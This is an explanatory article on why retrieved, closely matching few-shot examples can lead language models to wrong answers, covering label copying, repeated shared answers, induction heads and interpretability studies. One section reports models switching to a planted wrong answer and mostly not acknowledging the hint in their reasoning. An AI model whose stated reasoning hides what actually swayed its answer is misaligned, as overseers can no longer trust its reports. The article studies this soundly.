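# Why a closely matching example in the prompt can still leave a language model with the wrong answer

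## What does it mean for an example in the prompt to match a question?

A language model is a program that predicts, roughly word by word, how a piece of text continues. The text a user supplies is the prompt. To get a particular kind of answer, users can put a few solved examples in the prompt before the question, and they usually choose examples that resemble it. This generally raises accuracy. But there are well-documented cases in which a model answers wrongly even though the prompt contains a very similar solved example, sometimes on questions it answers correctly with no example at all.

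The *query* is the question the model has to answer. An *in-context example*, which research papers mostly call a "demonstration", is a solved case placed before the query in the prompt. It consists of an input and its answer, sometimes with the reasoning in between. *In-context learning* is the model's use of such examples to do a task without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the weights.

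*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model GPT-3 and tested it with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), or as many as would fit (few-shot), typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Despite the word "Learners" in its title, the paper leaves open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

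A short prompt of this kind, adapted from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looks like this:

```
Problem: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each.
How many balls does he have now?
Answer: 11

Problem: A cafeteria with 23 apples used 20 for lunch, then bought 6.
How many apples are there now?
Answer:
```

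The tennis ball problem is the in-context example, and the apple problem is the query. A few-shot prompt has several solved problems before the query; Wei and colleagues mostly used eight. In the case they print, the model answered 27 instead of 9. They then replaced the example's bare "11" with the working: five balls to start, two cans of three make six more, five and six make eleven. With this example, the model wrote out its own steps for the apples and reached 9. Written intermediate reasoning like this, in an example or in the model's output, is called a *chain of thought*. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, even without an example.

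Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, write the model's side of this as a probability. With C for the examples, x for the query and y₁, y₂, … for the successive pieces of the answer,

P(y | C, x) = P(y₁ | C, x) × P(y₂ | C, x, y₁) × P(y₃ | C, x, y₁, y₂) × …

The examples affect the answer only as text that comes before it. Nothing in the notation marks C as something to imitate, adapt or set aside. The model's training determines which of these it is likely to do.

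### How retrieval picks an example

Early few-shot prompts used one fixed set of examples for every query, which experimenters wrote by hand or drew at random. *Example retrieval*, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, picks examples separately for each query from a store of solved cases. The usual procedure is short:

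1. An embedding model turns every stored question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that stands for the text.
2. The same embedding model turns the query into a list of the same length.
3. A program scores each stored question against the query and sorts the store by score.
4. The program pastes the top few questions, with their answers, into the prompt ahead of the query.

The score is usually *cosine similarity*. If q is the query's embedding and x a stored question's, then

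cos(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where each length is the square root of the sum of the list's squared entries. A result of 1 means the two lists, drawn as arrows, point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Take a query at (3, 1), example A at (3, 2) and example B at (1, 3):

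cos(query, A) = (3×3 + 1×2) / (√10 × √13) = 11 / 11.40 ≈ 0.96

cos(query, B) = (3×1 + 1×3) / (√10 × √10) = 6 / 10 = 0.60

So A goes into the prompt. Straight-line distance, which some systems use instead, also ranks A closer, at 1.00 compared with 2.83 for B. Neither score, 0.96 or 0.60, measures whether the method that solves A also solves the query. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, the embedding model receives only the question, without its answer or working, so the method can affect the score only as far as it shows in the question's wording.

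### Alike in wording, different in method

Chung and colleagues give a pair of geometry questions that look alike but need different methods. The query has a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 60 and 80, and a perpendicular dropped from the right angle to the longest side. It asks for the length of one of the two resulting pieces, which is 64 and can be found using the triangle's area or similar triangles. The retrieved example also begins with a diagram of right-angled triangles and asks for a length. But each of its triangles has a 60° angle, which makes the shortest side half of the longest, so the solution is to halve 24 twice to get 6. Halving doesn't work for the query because its triangle has no 60° angle.

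These two questions have a strong *surface match*, which is similarity in wording, topic or format. They don't have a *procedural match*, which would mean that the same method solves both, however they are worded.

Embedding models can also miss a match between equivalent questions that are written differently. The equations x² + y² = 1 and √(a² + b²) = 1 are equivalent apart from their letters, yet Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026), in *MathNet*, report that embedding models often rank x + y = 1 as closer to the first equation than its equivalents. On their benchmark of competition problems, the best embedding models rank the equivalent problem first only about 5% of the time. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, give scores for one question from that benchmark, about when a sum of square roots stays below x. A copy with "<" flipped to ">" scored 0.860, while the same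 question with one letter renamed and the sum in compact notation scored 0.821 and came fourth.

Both figures come from a store in which Wen and colleagues planted decoys that keep a query's wording but change the mathematics. Google's embedding model ranked one of the query's own decoys first for 420 of the 500 queries that Rashid and Kellis ran. Retrieval is easier from an ordinary store. Rashid and Kellis also searched 336 records of an agent doing simulated household chores, with no planted decoys. With the strongest embedder, the nearest record followed the right type of procedure (such as heating something and then putting it somewhere) for 75% of queries, against 17% by chance. When they counted a record as correct only if it also involved a different object from the query's, the figure dropped to 18%, against 15% by chance. The search seems to have mostly found records with the same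 objects, which often followed the right procedure too.

That is why surface match works as well as it does and is hard to replace. Luo and colleagues observe that most retrieval systems compare language and few compare structure, because a query's structure is difficult to extract in many tasks. One often has to solve most of a problem to know which method it calls for.

### Why retrieval became standard

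Choosing prompt examples that are similar to the question took hold with GPT-3. Liu and colleagues had noticed that the model's accuracy depended heavily on which examples it was given. On film-review sentiment, it ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random sets of examples. They then tested 100 items from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers, filling the prompt with either the ten stored questions nearest to each item or the ten farthest from it. GPT-3 got 46.0% of the answers exactly right with the nearest questions and 31.0% with the farthest.

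Their main experiments compared near examples with an equal number of random ones. On ToTTo, where the model has to describe highlighted table cells in a sentence, near examples raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human-written sentences) from 28.4 to 40.3. On Natural Questions, they raised exact matches from 28.6% to 41.6%. The paper's abstract gives these gains as 41.9% and 45.5%, which are percentages of the scores with random examples. In points, the gains are 11.9 and 13.0, which is still a lot for a change to the prompt alone.

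On TriviaQA, however, examples picked by a general-purpose embedder gave 57.5%, slightly below the 59.2% from random ones. Only embedders trained further on sentence pairs did better than random selection, at up to 62.4%.

A control in the same study is relevant to copying, the habit of giving an example's answer when the query calls for a different one. Liu and colleagues left out GPT-3 and returned the answer to the nearest stored question, which was right 24.0% of the time on Natural Questions. The store probably held many near-duplicates of the test questions, and part of GPT-3's gain could have come from reading the answer off an example. One query asked which garden served as the model for the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence. The retrieved examples included nearly the same question, with "The Persian style of architecture" as its answer. Using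 an example's answer improves scores on a benchmark like that, but those scores are little help in predicting what happens when the nearest question has a different answer.

Later work has found that retrieving similar examples helps more reliably on classification tasks than on reasoning tasks, but the usual advice is still to choose examples close to the question. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells users to make examples closely mirror the actual use case and to vary them enough that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns.

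### Telling whether the example caused the error

A wrong answer after a closely matching example doesn't show that the example caused the error, since the model might have failed without it. To find out, one has to run the same query with no example, with a random example from the same store, and with the matching example. If the model is right with no example and wrong with the matching one, the example is suspect. If the model is also wrong with a random example, the problem is probably the presence of any example rather than the similarity of the matching one.

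*Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset* (Li, Chaudhary and Bhaskara, 2026) tests all three conditions on eight small open models of roughly 2 to 8 billion weights, with five examples per prompt. The table shows the average change in accuracy from zero-shot, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Task | Random examples | Nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | is a sentence subjective or objective? | +7.5 | +23.6 |
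| MathQA | maths word problems | +2.7 | +11.2 |
| AQUA | algebra word problems | +3.1 | +7.6 |
| QNLI | does a sentence answer a question? | +5.5 | +6.3 |
| SST-2 | film-review sentiment, two grades | +3.4 | +6.0 |
| SST-5 | film-review sentiment, five grades | −1.1 | +3.7 |
| StrategyQA | yes/no questions that need several facts | −1.8 | −1.2 |

On StrategyQA, the models did slightly worse with the nearest examples than with none. They did a little worse still with random examples, so these results don't suggest that similarity caused the loss. The loss itself is uncertain, because results varied by about 4 points from model to model. One StrategyQA question is whether the ship that recovered Apollo 13 was named after a World War II battle. The retrieved examples matched its topic, covering Apollo missions and lunar landings, but none contained the facts about the ship needed to answer it.

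More often, experiments leave out the zero-shot run. Liu and colleagues' main results don't include one, so they show that near examples beat random ones, but not whether the random ones helped or hurt compared with no examples. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) describes prompts with ten fully worked examples, each for a different task from the same scientific domain as the query. Accuracy with these prompts stayed below zero-shot. An experiment that only compared sets of examples with each other would have missed this loss. OpenAI's help pages advise users to start zero-shot, move to few-shot if that fails, and fine-tune only after trying both. Following this order also produces the zero-shot baseline.

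Further controls can narrow down which features of a near example affect accuracy. Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, kept the categories that retrieval had found but swapped the nearest examples for others from the same categories. Accuracy fell in sorting users' requests by intent but hardly changed in labeling emotions. For emotions, which categories appeared in the prompt seems to have mattered more than how closely the examples matched the question.

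Wen and colleagues added a condition in which experts chose the related problem, to separate the value of a good example from the quality of the search. By human grading, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 76.8% with no example, 75.2% with one found by an embedding search, and 86.6% with one chosen by experts. These scores suggest that the problem lay in the search, but there were only 35 test problems, the margins of error were as large as 6 or 7 points, and Gemini-3-Pro did best with the embedding search.

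A single changed answer is weak evidence that an example misled a model. Rashid and Kellis gave a DeepSeek model 210 competition problems under three conditions: with no example, with an equivalent problem and its solution, and with an unrelated problem in similar wording. Compared with no example, the equivalent problem turned 13 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, a difference well within chance. The unrelated problem turned 11 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right. Any one of those 24 newly wrong answers would look like a clear case of an example misleading the model. A convincing demonstration needs either many queries or repeated runs of the same one. It also needs problems that the model can get either right or wrong. On the problems this model finished within its output limit under all three conditions, it was right at least 97% of the time in each.

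## When does a model copy the example's answer?

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that wrong answers in a prompt's examples did very little damage. It tested six language models, including GPT-3, on tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and answering multiple-choice questions, with 16 solved examples in each prompt. Replacing the answer in every example with one picked at random from the possible answers lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. If the models had been taking their answers from the examples, scores should have fallen much further.

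In many of these tasks, the answer is one of a few fixed *labels*, such as "positive" and "negative". With two labels, about half of random labels are right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried examples with only wrong labels. With these, MetaICL, a model with extra training in using examples, kept 92% of the gain it got from correct examples on classification tasks and all of it on multiple-choice questions. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the gain on multiple-choice questions, but its classification scores dropped by nearly 10%.

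Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in all but one set-up, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method. The examples seem to have shown the models which labels were available, what sort of text to expect and how to lay out an answer, but the models mostly used what they had already learned to choose the label for each input.

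But Min and colleagues drew their examples at random, and a random set of 16 probably contains nothing much like the query. Example retrieval puts the closest cases it can find into the prompt, and close cases produce a different result.

### Wrong labels do more harm when the example is close

In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) ran the comparison with GPT-J on three sets of reviews, using either random examples or the nearest ones. Replacing correct labels with random ones again made little difference with random examples, but made results much worse with the nearest ones.

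They illustrate this by asking the model to label a review of a player, presumably a music player, as "great" or "terrible". Their two prompts contain the same three example reviews and differ only in the second review's label.

| Review | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1: gives a Symantec product zero stars | great | great |
| Example 2: "This player is not worth any price" | great | terrible |
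| Example 3: no complaints about the player so far | terrible | terrible |
| Query: maybe a cool player, but "not worth the price" | model answers great | model answers terrible |

The second example is close to a rewording of the query, and the model's answer changes with that example's label. But changing that label also changes the majority label, from "great" on two of the three examples in the first prompt to "terrible" on two of the three in the second. A model that chose the majority label would have given the same two answers.

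Lyu and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which one example was identical to the query and had either the right or the wrong label. They used CR, a two-label set of customer reviews, and counted how often the model gave that example's label. For comparison, the lower two rows of the table come from the models' accuracy on CR with no examples.

| | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the attached label when it was right | 90.8% | 94.2% |
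| Gave the attached label when it was wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |
| Gives the right label with no examples | 73.2% | 57.2% |
| Gives the wrong label with no examples | 26.8% | 42.8% |

The figures for wrong labels are much better evidence of copying than those for right labels. When the example's label is right, a model that ignores the example and judges the review well will give the same label as one that copies. These two models give different answers only when the label is wrong. Without examples, GPT-J would have given the wrong label only about 27% of the time, but it did so 73.9% of the time when the prompt contained the identical example with that label. Assuming it also kept all the errors it would have made anyway, the example changed about 64% of its otherwise correct answers to wrong ones. The effect is even larger compared with an ordinary few-shot prompt, because GPT-J scored 84.4%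 on CR with 16 random, correctly labelled examples.

These percentages may not carry over to everyday use, because the test used an unusual way of getting an answer out of the model. With C for the examples, x for the query and y for a label, the two common methods are:

```
direct:   choose the label y with the highest P(y | C, x)
channel:  choose the label y with the highest P(x | C, y)
```

Lyu and colleagues used channel scoring for this test. It puts each label in turn before the query and compares how probable the query's text is after each one. If the same text already appears in the prompt after one of the labels, the model can easily predict it after that label. This could make copying look stronger than it would with direct scoring, which is close to what happens when a user asks a question.

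### Two ways to discourage copying

Lyu and colleagues wanted to build prompts without any labelled data. If labels hardly matter, a program could fetch sentences similar to the query from a large collection of ordinary text, attach random labels and use them as examples. But a close sentence with a random label will often lead the model to copy a wrong answer, so they used two techniques to prevent this.

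The first method finds the sentences closest to the query, then uses the sentence next to each of them in the original text as an example. The examples still come from the same kind of text, such as product reviews, but they no longer mean almost the same thing as the query.

The second is to use synonyms as labels. The examples are labeled "good" and "bad", while the model has to choose between "great" and "terrible". The labels have similar meanings, but the model can't copy its answer from the examples.

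GPT-J's scores on CR, with channel scoring, were:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Random sentences, random labels | 77.8% |
| Nearest sentences, random labels | 62.1% |
| Neighbouring sentences, random synonym labels | 80.1% |

The second and third rows differ only in how close the sentences are. Both use sentences from the same collection with random labels, but GPT-J scored 15.7 points lower with the nearest sentences than with random ones. CR is the most extreme of the study's nine datasets. GPT-J did worse with the nearest sentences on six of them and slightly better on three. GPT-NeoX, a larger open model, stayed above its no-example score on CR, rising from 57.2% with no examples to 62.4% with the nearest sentences and 79.0% with both devices.

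Another comparison also suggests that the models were copying the label word itself. Across six datasets, GPT-J did better when the examples had random English words as labels than when they had the real labels, and better still when they had synonyms of the real labels. It is hard to see why a meaningless label would beat a real one unless the model was copying the real one.

Neither method is much use outside the classification of single sentences, which is all that Lyu and colleagues tested. One needs neighbouring sentences, which a stored, solved maths problem doesn't have, and the other needs a one-word synonym for the answer, which a written explanation doesn't have. A third method they tried is easier to use on other tasks. It picks 16 sentences at random from the nearest 4,096, and this also did better than taking the 16 nearest.

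### Repeating the answer that every example shares

A model can also repeat an answer because all the examples have it, even if none of them is close to the query. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, tested this with a design from infant psychology, in which an experimenter hides a toy under box A several times and lets a baby fetch it, then hides it under box B while the baby watches. Babies aged 8 to 12 months often still reach for box A, which psychologists call the A-not-B error.

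For language models, Han and colleagues cut multiple-choice questions down to two options and reordered them so that A was the right answer in every example. The right answer to the query was B. They compared this with ordinary prompts on 100 questions per task. These are the accuracies with 25 examples in the prompt, on maths word problems and on questions of common sense:

| Model | MathQA, ordinary | MathQA, all A | CommonsenseQA, ordinary | CommonsenseQA, all A |
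|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b | 36% | 6% | 92% | 62% |
| Llama3-70b | 28% | 24% | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen1.5-7b | 86% | 92% | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen1.5-72b | 50% | 28% | 94% | 92% |

The fall from 36% to 6% is far too large to be chance, even with only 100 questions. But 36% is already below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so something was going wrong with Llama3-8b even on the ordinary prompts. Its results with three examples are easier to interpret, because accuracy started at 62% and fell to 22%. The differences of 2 to 4 points elsewhere in the table mean little with samples this small.

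When all the examples had the answer A, Qwen1.5-7b's accuracy on MathQA rose from 64% to 88% with three examples. Han and colleagues suspected that the model favored one of the letters A and B, so they reran the test with other letters. When the examples all had the answer C and the right answer was D, accuracy with 25 examples was 34% below its ordinary level. With E and F, it was 41% below. So this model also repeated the shared answer, and a preference for one letter had probably hidden this in the first test.

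Asking for an explanation along with the answer helped somewhat. It raised Llama3-8b's accuracy on MathQA with 25 "all A" examples from 6% to 18%, but the model got 48% when it explained its answer with no examples. Examples with different answers can also lower accuracy. In a version with five options, 80 examples were split evenly among the answers A, B, C and D, and the query's answer was E. Both Llama3 models did much worse than with examples that covered all five letters.

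These failures need different fixes. If the model is repeating an answer that the examples share, the prompt writer can keep the similar example and vary the other examples' answers. That may not help if the model is copying the answer from the nearest example.

Retrieval can easily produce both conditions at once. Suppose a support desk's system retrieves five old tickets about late parcels, all resolved with a refund, for a customer who would rather wait for a late parcel. If the model offers a refund, nobody can tell from that one prompt whether it copied the closest ticket or followed all five. A test could use examples with mixed answers and swap the nearest example's answer with a different answer from a more distant example. The number of examples with each answer stays the same, so the count can't explain a change in the model's output.

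### Do newer models still do this?

GPT-J dates from 2021 and Llama 3 from 2024. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of either experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, but some newer experiments come close.

Chua and Evans (2025) ran the test closest to the identical-example test, in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* They put a multiple-choice question in the prompt with a wrong answer attached, followed it with other solved questions, and then asked the same question again. They told the model to ignore any incorrect labels and to think step by step, and counted how often it switched from its usual answer to the planted one. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, switched on 9.5% of questions, GPT-4o on 12.3% and a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model on 21.8%. Across ten models, the rate ranged from 7.4% to 25.2%. A harmless change to the prompt's wording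 made the same models switch only 1% to 4% of the time.

These rates are well below the roughly 64% for GPT-J. That could be because the models are better, but they were also warned, had room to reason, and answered normally instead of through channel scoring. Training can also reduce the effect. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which introduced this test on GPT-3.5, reports that training against one kind of misleading hint cut biased reasoning on other kinds from 43% to 27% on average.

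Chua and Evans include a case in which the Gemini reasoning model abandons a better answer for the one given in the prompt. The question asks which defendant is most likely to be criminally responsible for a death. In one option, the defendant stabs a man and pushes him out of a car, and a drunk driver runs him over as he lies in the road. In another, the defendant shoots a man, who dies when an earthquake destroys the hospital treating him. The model first reasoned that the stabbing had the stronger causal link to the death. It then noted that the prompt gave the earthquake option as the best answer, reconsidered the question and chose that option.

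Reasoning models didn't switch answers clearly less often than the others, but their responses acknowledged the planted answer's influence more often. This happened in 49% of switches for the Gemini reasoning model, 25% for DeepSeek R1, and no more than 2% for any model without reasoning training.

The closest newer test of repeated answers is in *ABCD* (2026). It uses nonsense questions with four options, so a model that can only guess should score about 25%. Models scored about that when the options were in random order, but some reached 95% when the position of the right answer followed a pattern shown by five examples in the prompt. Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, both from 2025, still scored high after dashes replaced the letters in front of the options. Newer models therefore do pick up the pattern, but this is weaker evidence of error than the A-not-B result because a nonsense question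 has no better answer for the pattern to override.

Models that take images as well as text have a related problem, even when every example is correct. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) reports that the small model Qwen2-VL-2B sorted pictures into four categories with 94% accuracy when it had no examples, but only 38% after 64 correctly labelled ones. Accuracy also dropped in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025. Rostami proposes to detect the problem with a *copy rate*, the share of answers that match the label of the last example. With four equally common labels, a model that judged every picture correctly would match the last label about a quarter of the time, so only a copy rate well above 25% suggests copying.

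Current models still copy, though how often depends on the test. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on prompts where a nearby example's answer conflicted with the answer that fits the whole prompt, and about a third of the models preferred the copied answer. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) describes a similar error in models, including Claude Opus 4.6, that have to read values off a picture with repeated elements. In their written reasoning, the models often note that one element differs from the rest, and sometimes state its correct value, but then give it the same value as the others. That test has no solved examples, but the reasoning resembles that in the case of the two defendants.

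### When reusing the example's answer is right

Often the example's answer is also the query's answer, and then a model should copy it. In the identical-example test, GPT-J gave the right label 90.8% of the time when the example had that label, compared with 73.2% with no examples. The tendency to copy, which did so much harm when the example's label was wrong, raised accuracy by 17.6 points here.

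Suppose the nearest example's answer is right for the query with probability p, and the model would be right with probability a if it worked out the answer itself. Always reusing the example's answer improves accuracy only if p is greater than a. On the factual questions that Liu and colleagues gave to GPT-3, the nearest example's answer was right less often than GPT-3 was with random examples, so reusing every answer would have lowered accuracy. Yet GPT-3 with near examples was right more often than both, so it must have reused answers selectively or got something else from the examples.

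Being selective means checking whether anything that matters has changed between the example and the query, which isn't always possible from the prompt. A user who supplies a case identical to the query, with a surprising answer, may have made a mistake or be stating a rule. For instance, a shop might want all reviews that mention price filed as complaints, even friendly ones, and a model that "corrected" the label would be wrong. The warning in Chua and Evans's prompts removes most of this doubt, so the switches they counted are easier to call mistakes than those in the test by Lyu and colleagues.

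A model should clearly reuse an example's answer when the example is a stored correction, such as a user's fix to the translation of a sentence they now submit in slightly different words. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, tested this on four open models of 1 to 8 billion weights by placing a paraphrase of the query, with the correct output, among unrelated examples. They had fine-tuned the models on prompts that already contained examples. Models trained with random examples gained little from closely related ones in the prompt. Models trained only with similar examples did use them, but were also more likely to copy when nothing in the prompt was relevant.

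One of these models had to translate into Tamil a sentence saying that the Iraq Study Group had presented its report that day. The prompt included an example about a fire during a riot at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison, and the model copied that example's translation word for word. The two sentences have little in common besides Iraq. Malu and colleagues got better results by mixing the training prompts so that half had random examples, a quarter had similar ones, and a quarter had one similar example among random ones. They also added some paraphrases of the query with the correct output. A model trained this way translated the sentence about the report, although it mistranslated the study group as journalists.

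## What happens inside a model when it copies?

The experiments so far compared prompts with answers. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can also record the calculations in between and change some of them to see whether the answer changes.

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that each layer updates. *Attention* is the part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. A layer has many *attention heads*, and each head gives every earlier token a weight and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

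### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can work together to repeat a sequence. If the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the two heads can make the model more likely to predict "sat" next.

1. A head in an early layer adds to each token some information about the token before it. The numbers for "sat" now also record that "cat" came just before.
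2. At the last token, the second "cat", a head in a later layer searches for a token that followed an earlier "cat". It finds "sat" and gives it a high weight.
3. The same head raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

Olsson and colleagues call the head in steps 2 and 3 an *induction head*. With A and B standing for any two tokens, its rule is

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

Researchers find induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. On the second pass, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token on the first pass and makes it more probable. Because the sequence is random, the model can't be completing a phrase memorized during training. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that in such a test, about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B give at least 0.3 of their attention to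 the right earlier token, and a few give it as much as 0.98.

Few-shot examples rarely repeat the query word for word, so literal repetition can't explain much of their effect. Olsson and colleagues proposed that some heads in large models also make approximate matches. Such a head would match two reviews that complain about a price and promote the first review's label as the answer for the second. The evidence for this was strongest in small models, where removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same point in training.

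The ability to copy and the ability to learn a task from examples don't have to appear together. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that gives a model no credit for predicting tokens that an induction head could have supplied. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads, but they still learned tasks from examples when the answers weren't in the prompt.

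### From repeated words to repeated labels

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces approximate matching in three models of 3 to 4 billion weights. The prompts contain sentences with meaningless labels, such as "bar" for a complaint about cold soup and "foo" for a sentence about a lovely evening. The model has to label a new sentence.

In the middle layers, about 20 heads add information about the kind of sentence, such as complaint or compliment, to the model's representation of the label that follows it. When the model reaches the query, about 90 heads in later layers attend to the labels that followed the same kind of sentence and copy them. About two dozen others make the most recent label less likely, which offsets a tendency to repeat it. This copying is close to what Olsson and colleagues had proposed, except that the heads match the kind of sentence instead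 of a repeated word.

Gao and Gao measured the effect of each head in *nats*, the unit of natural logarithms. A change of one nat multiplies the ratio between two answers' probabilities by about 2.7. In Qwen3-4B, disabling 20 of the copying heads lowered the right label's score by 0.74 nats, while disabling 20 random heads from the same layers did not lower it. Disabling any single copying head lowered it by at most 0.09 nats.

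In these prompts, the label of a similar sentence is the right answer, so the model ought to copy it. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, tested what happens when that label is wrong. They gave Llama-2-7B a prompt that labels an apple red, a lime green and a grape purple, then asks about the lime again. Then they changed "green" to "gold". They used the *logit lens*, which converts the numbers in a middle layer into a ranking of words, as if that layer were the last. They took a high rank for the word "color" at the lime example's label as a sign that the model had recognised the task, and "color" ranked lower when the label was "gold". At layer 20, the position that had to produce the answer gave "gold" more attention than any other label. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's state at that position held less about the task and more about gold.

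This is a single case, and a high attention weight doesn't prove that "gold" changed the answer. But the same study also measured answers in eight models of up to 40 billion weights, including GPT-J, which copied so many wrong labels in the test by Lyu and colleagues. On tasks the models recognised, accuracy was lower when the prompt included the query with a wrong label than when it had only dissimilar examples. Smaller models tended to give the wrong label, while larger ones more often kept to what they had learned in training. On two tasks the models didn't recognise, sorting questions by type and messages by emotion, the larger models copied more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at spotting the similar example, which only helps if its label is right.

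*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found signs that a model can reach the right answer and then lose it. The prompts gave eight examples, all labelled "cat", and then described a dog. Six models of up to 8 billion weights answered "dog" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had both labels. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens favoured "dog" almost every time, but three layers later it never did. However, these tests included only descriptions of dogs, so the result would be the same if the middle layers favoured "dog" whatever the description.

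Liu's other evidence comes from changing the model's calculation. *Activation patching* means pasting some of the numbers from one run of a model into another. Liu ran Pythia-1B on a prompt with both labels and pasted the attention outputs of three layers into the run where every label was "cat". The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 it has in the run with both labels. Setting the heads that most favoured "cat" to zero didn't restore "dog", and lowered accuracy on ordinary prompts. These heads seem to promote labels in general, so right answers depend on them too.

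### A task where copying and the rule give different answers

In most few-shot tests, a model that copies a similar example and one that works out the rule give the same answer. Yang and colleagues designed a task with made-up words in which they don't. A shortened prompt looks like this:

```
small dap = dap-il
big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um
many pab = pab-nak
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
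big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug =
```

"Big" adds -or and "many" adds -nak, so the answer is *wug-or-nak*. No example combines "big" with "many". Yang and colleagues count "big one zud" as the closest example because it shares the first word of the request, and copying both its endings gives *wug-or-um*. The full prompts have two lines of each kind in shuffled order. Every prompt has new words and endings, so a model can't have learned the answer in training.

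They compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

m = log p(rule) − log p(copy)

P(copy) = p(copy) / (p(copy) + p(rule)) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

Suppose a model gives the rule's answer, *wug-or-nak*, a probability of 0.02 and the copy, *wug-or-um*, a probability of 0.06. Then m = log(0.02 / 0.06) ≈ −1.10, and P(copy) = 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75. The value of m is positive when the rule's answer is more probable than the copy, and negative when it is less probable.

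In this example, the remaining 0.92 of the probability goes to other answers. So a model with a P(copy) of 0.75 can write the copy much less often than three times out of four. Pythia-1.4B averaged 0.75, but it wrote the copy on only 19% of prompts and the right form on 1%. Mostly it wrote another combination from the prompt or stopped after one ending.

Of the 17 open models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had 0.30 or less, and three were in between. The table shows some models from each group. "Ranks first" is how often the right form was the most probable of the four possible combinations, compared with 25% by guessing.

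| Model | P(copy) | Right form ranks first | Writes right form | Writes copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.73 | 12% | 5% | 36% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% |

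Size doesn't explain the split. Pythia-12B copies, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, follows the rule. Five of the six copying models are Pythias, which date from 2023 and trained on 300 billion tokens, a small amount by later standards. But the amount of training doesn't fully explain the split either. In a separate set of training runs, OLMoE never came to favor the rule, even though it trained on 5 trillion tokens.

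### Which words in the prompt decide the answer

To find out which words the answer depends on, Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the answer position to chosen words while leaving those words in the prompt. In Pythia-2.8B, blocking the -um in the closest example raised m from −2.1 to +2.6 nats, which made the rule's answer more likely than the copy. In Qwen3-8B, blocking the word "many" in the query lowered m from +8.9 to −1.5, which made the copy more likely. Blocking unrelated lines hardly changed m in either model. When they repeated the calculation with more precise arithmetic, the effects in the Pythia models were smaller but in the same direction.

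The study sums up the balance between these two effects as

D = |effect of blocking the closest ending| − |effect of blocking the requested value|

The "requested value" is the second word of the request ("many" in the example). For Qwen3-8B, D is 0.87 − 10.41 = −9.54, which means the query's wording controls the choice. For Pythia-2.8B, D is about +2, so the closest example has more control.

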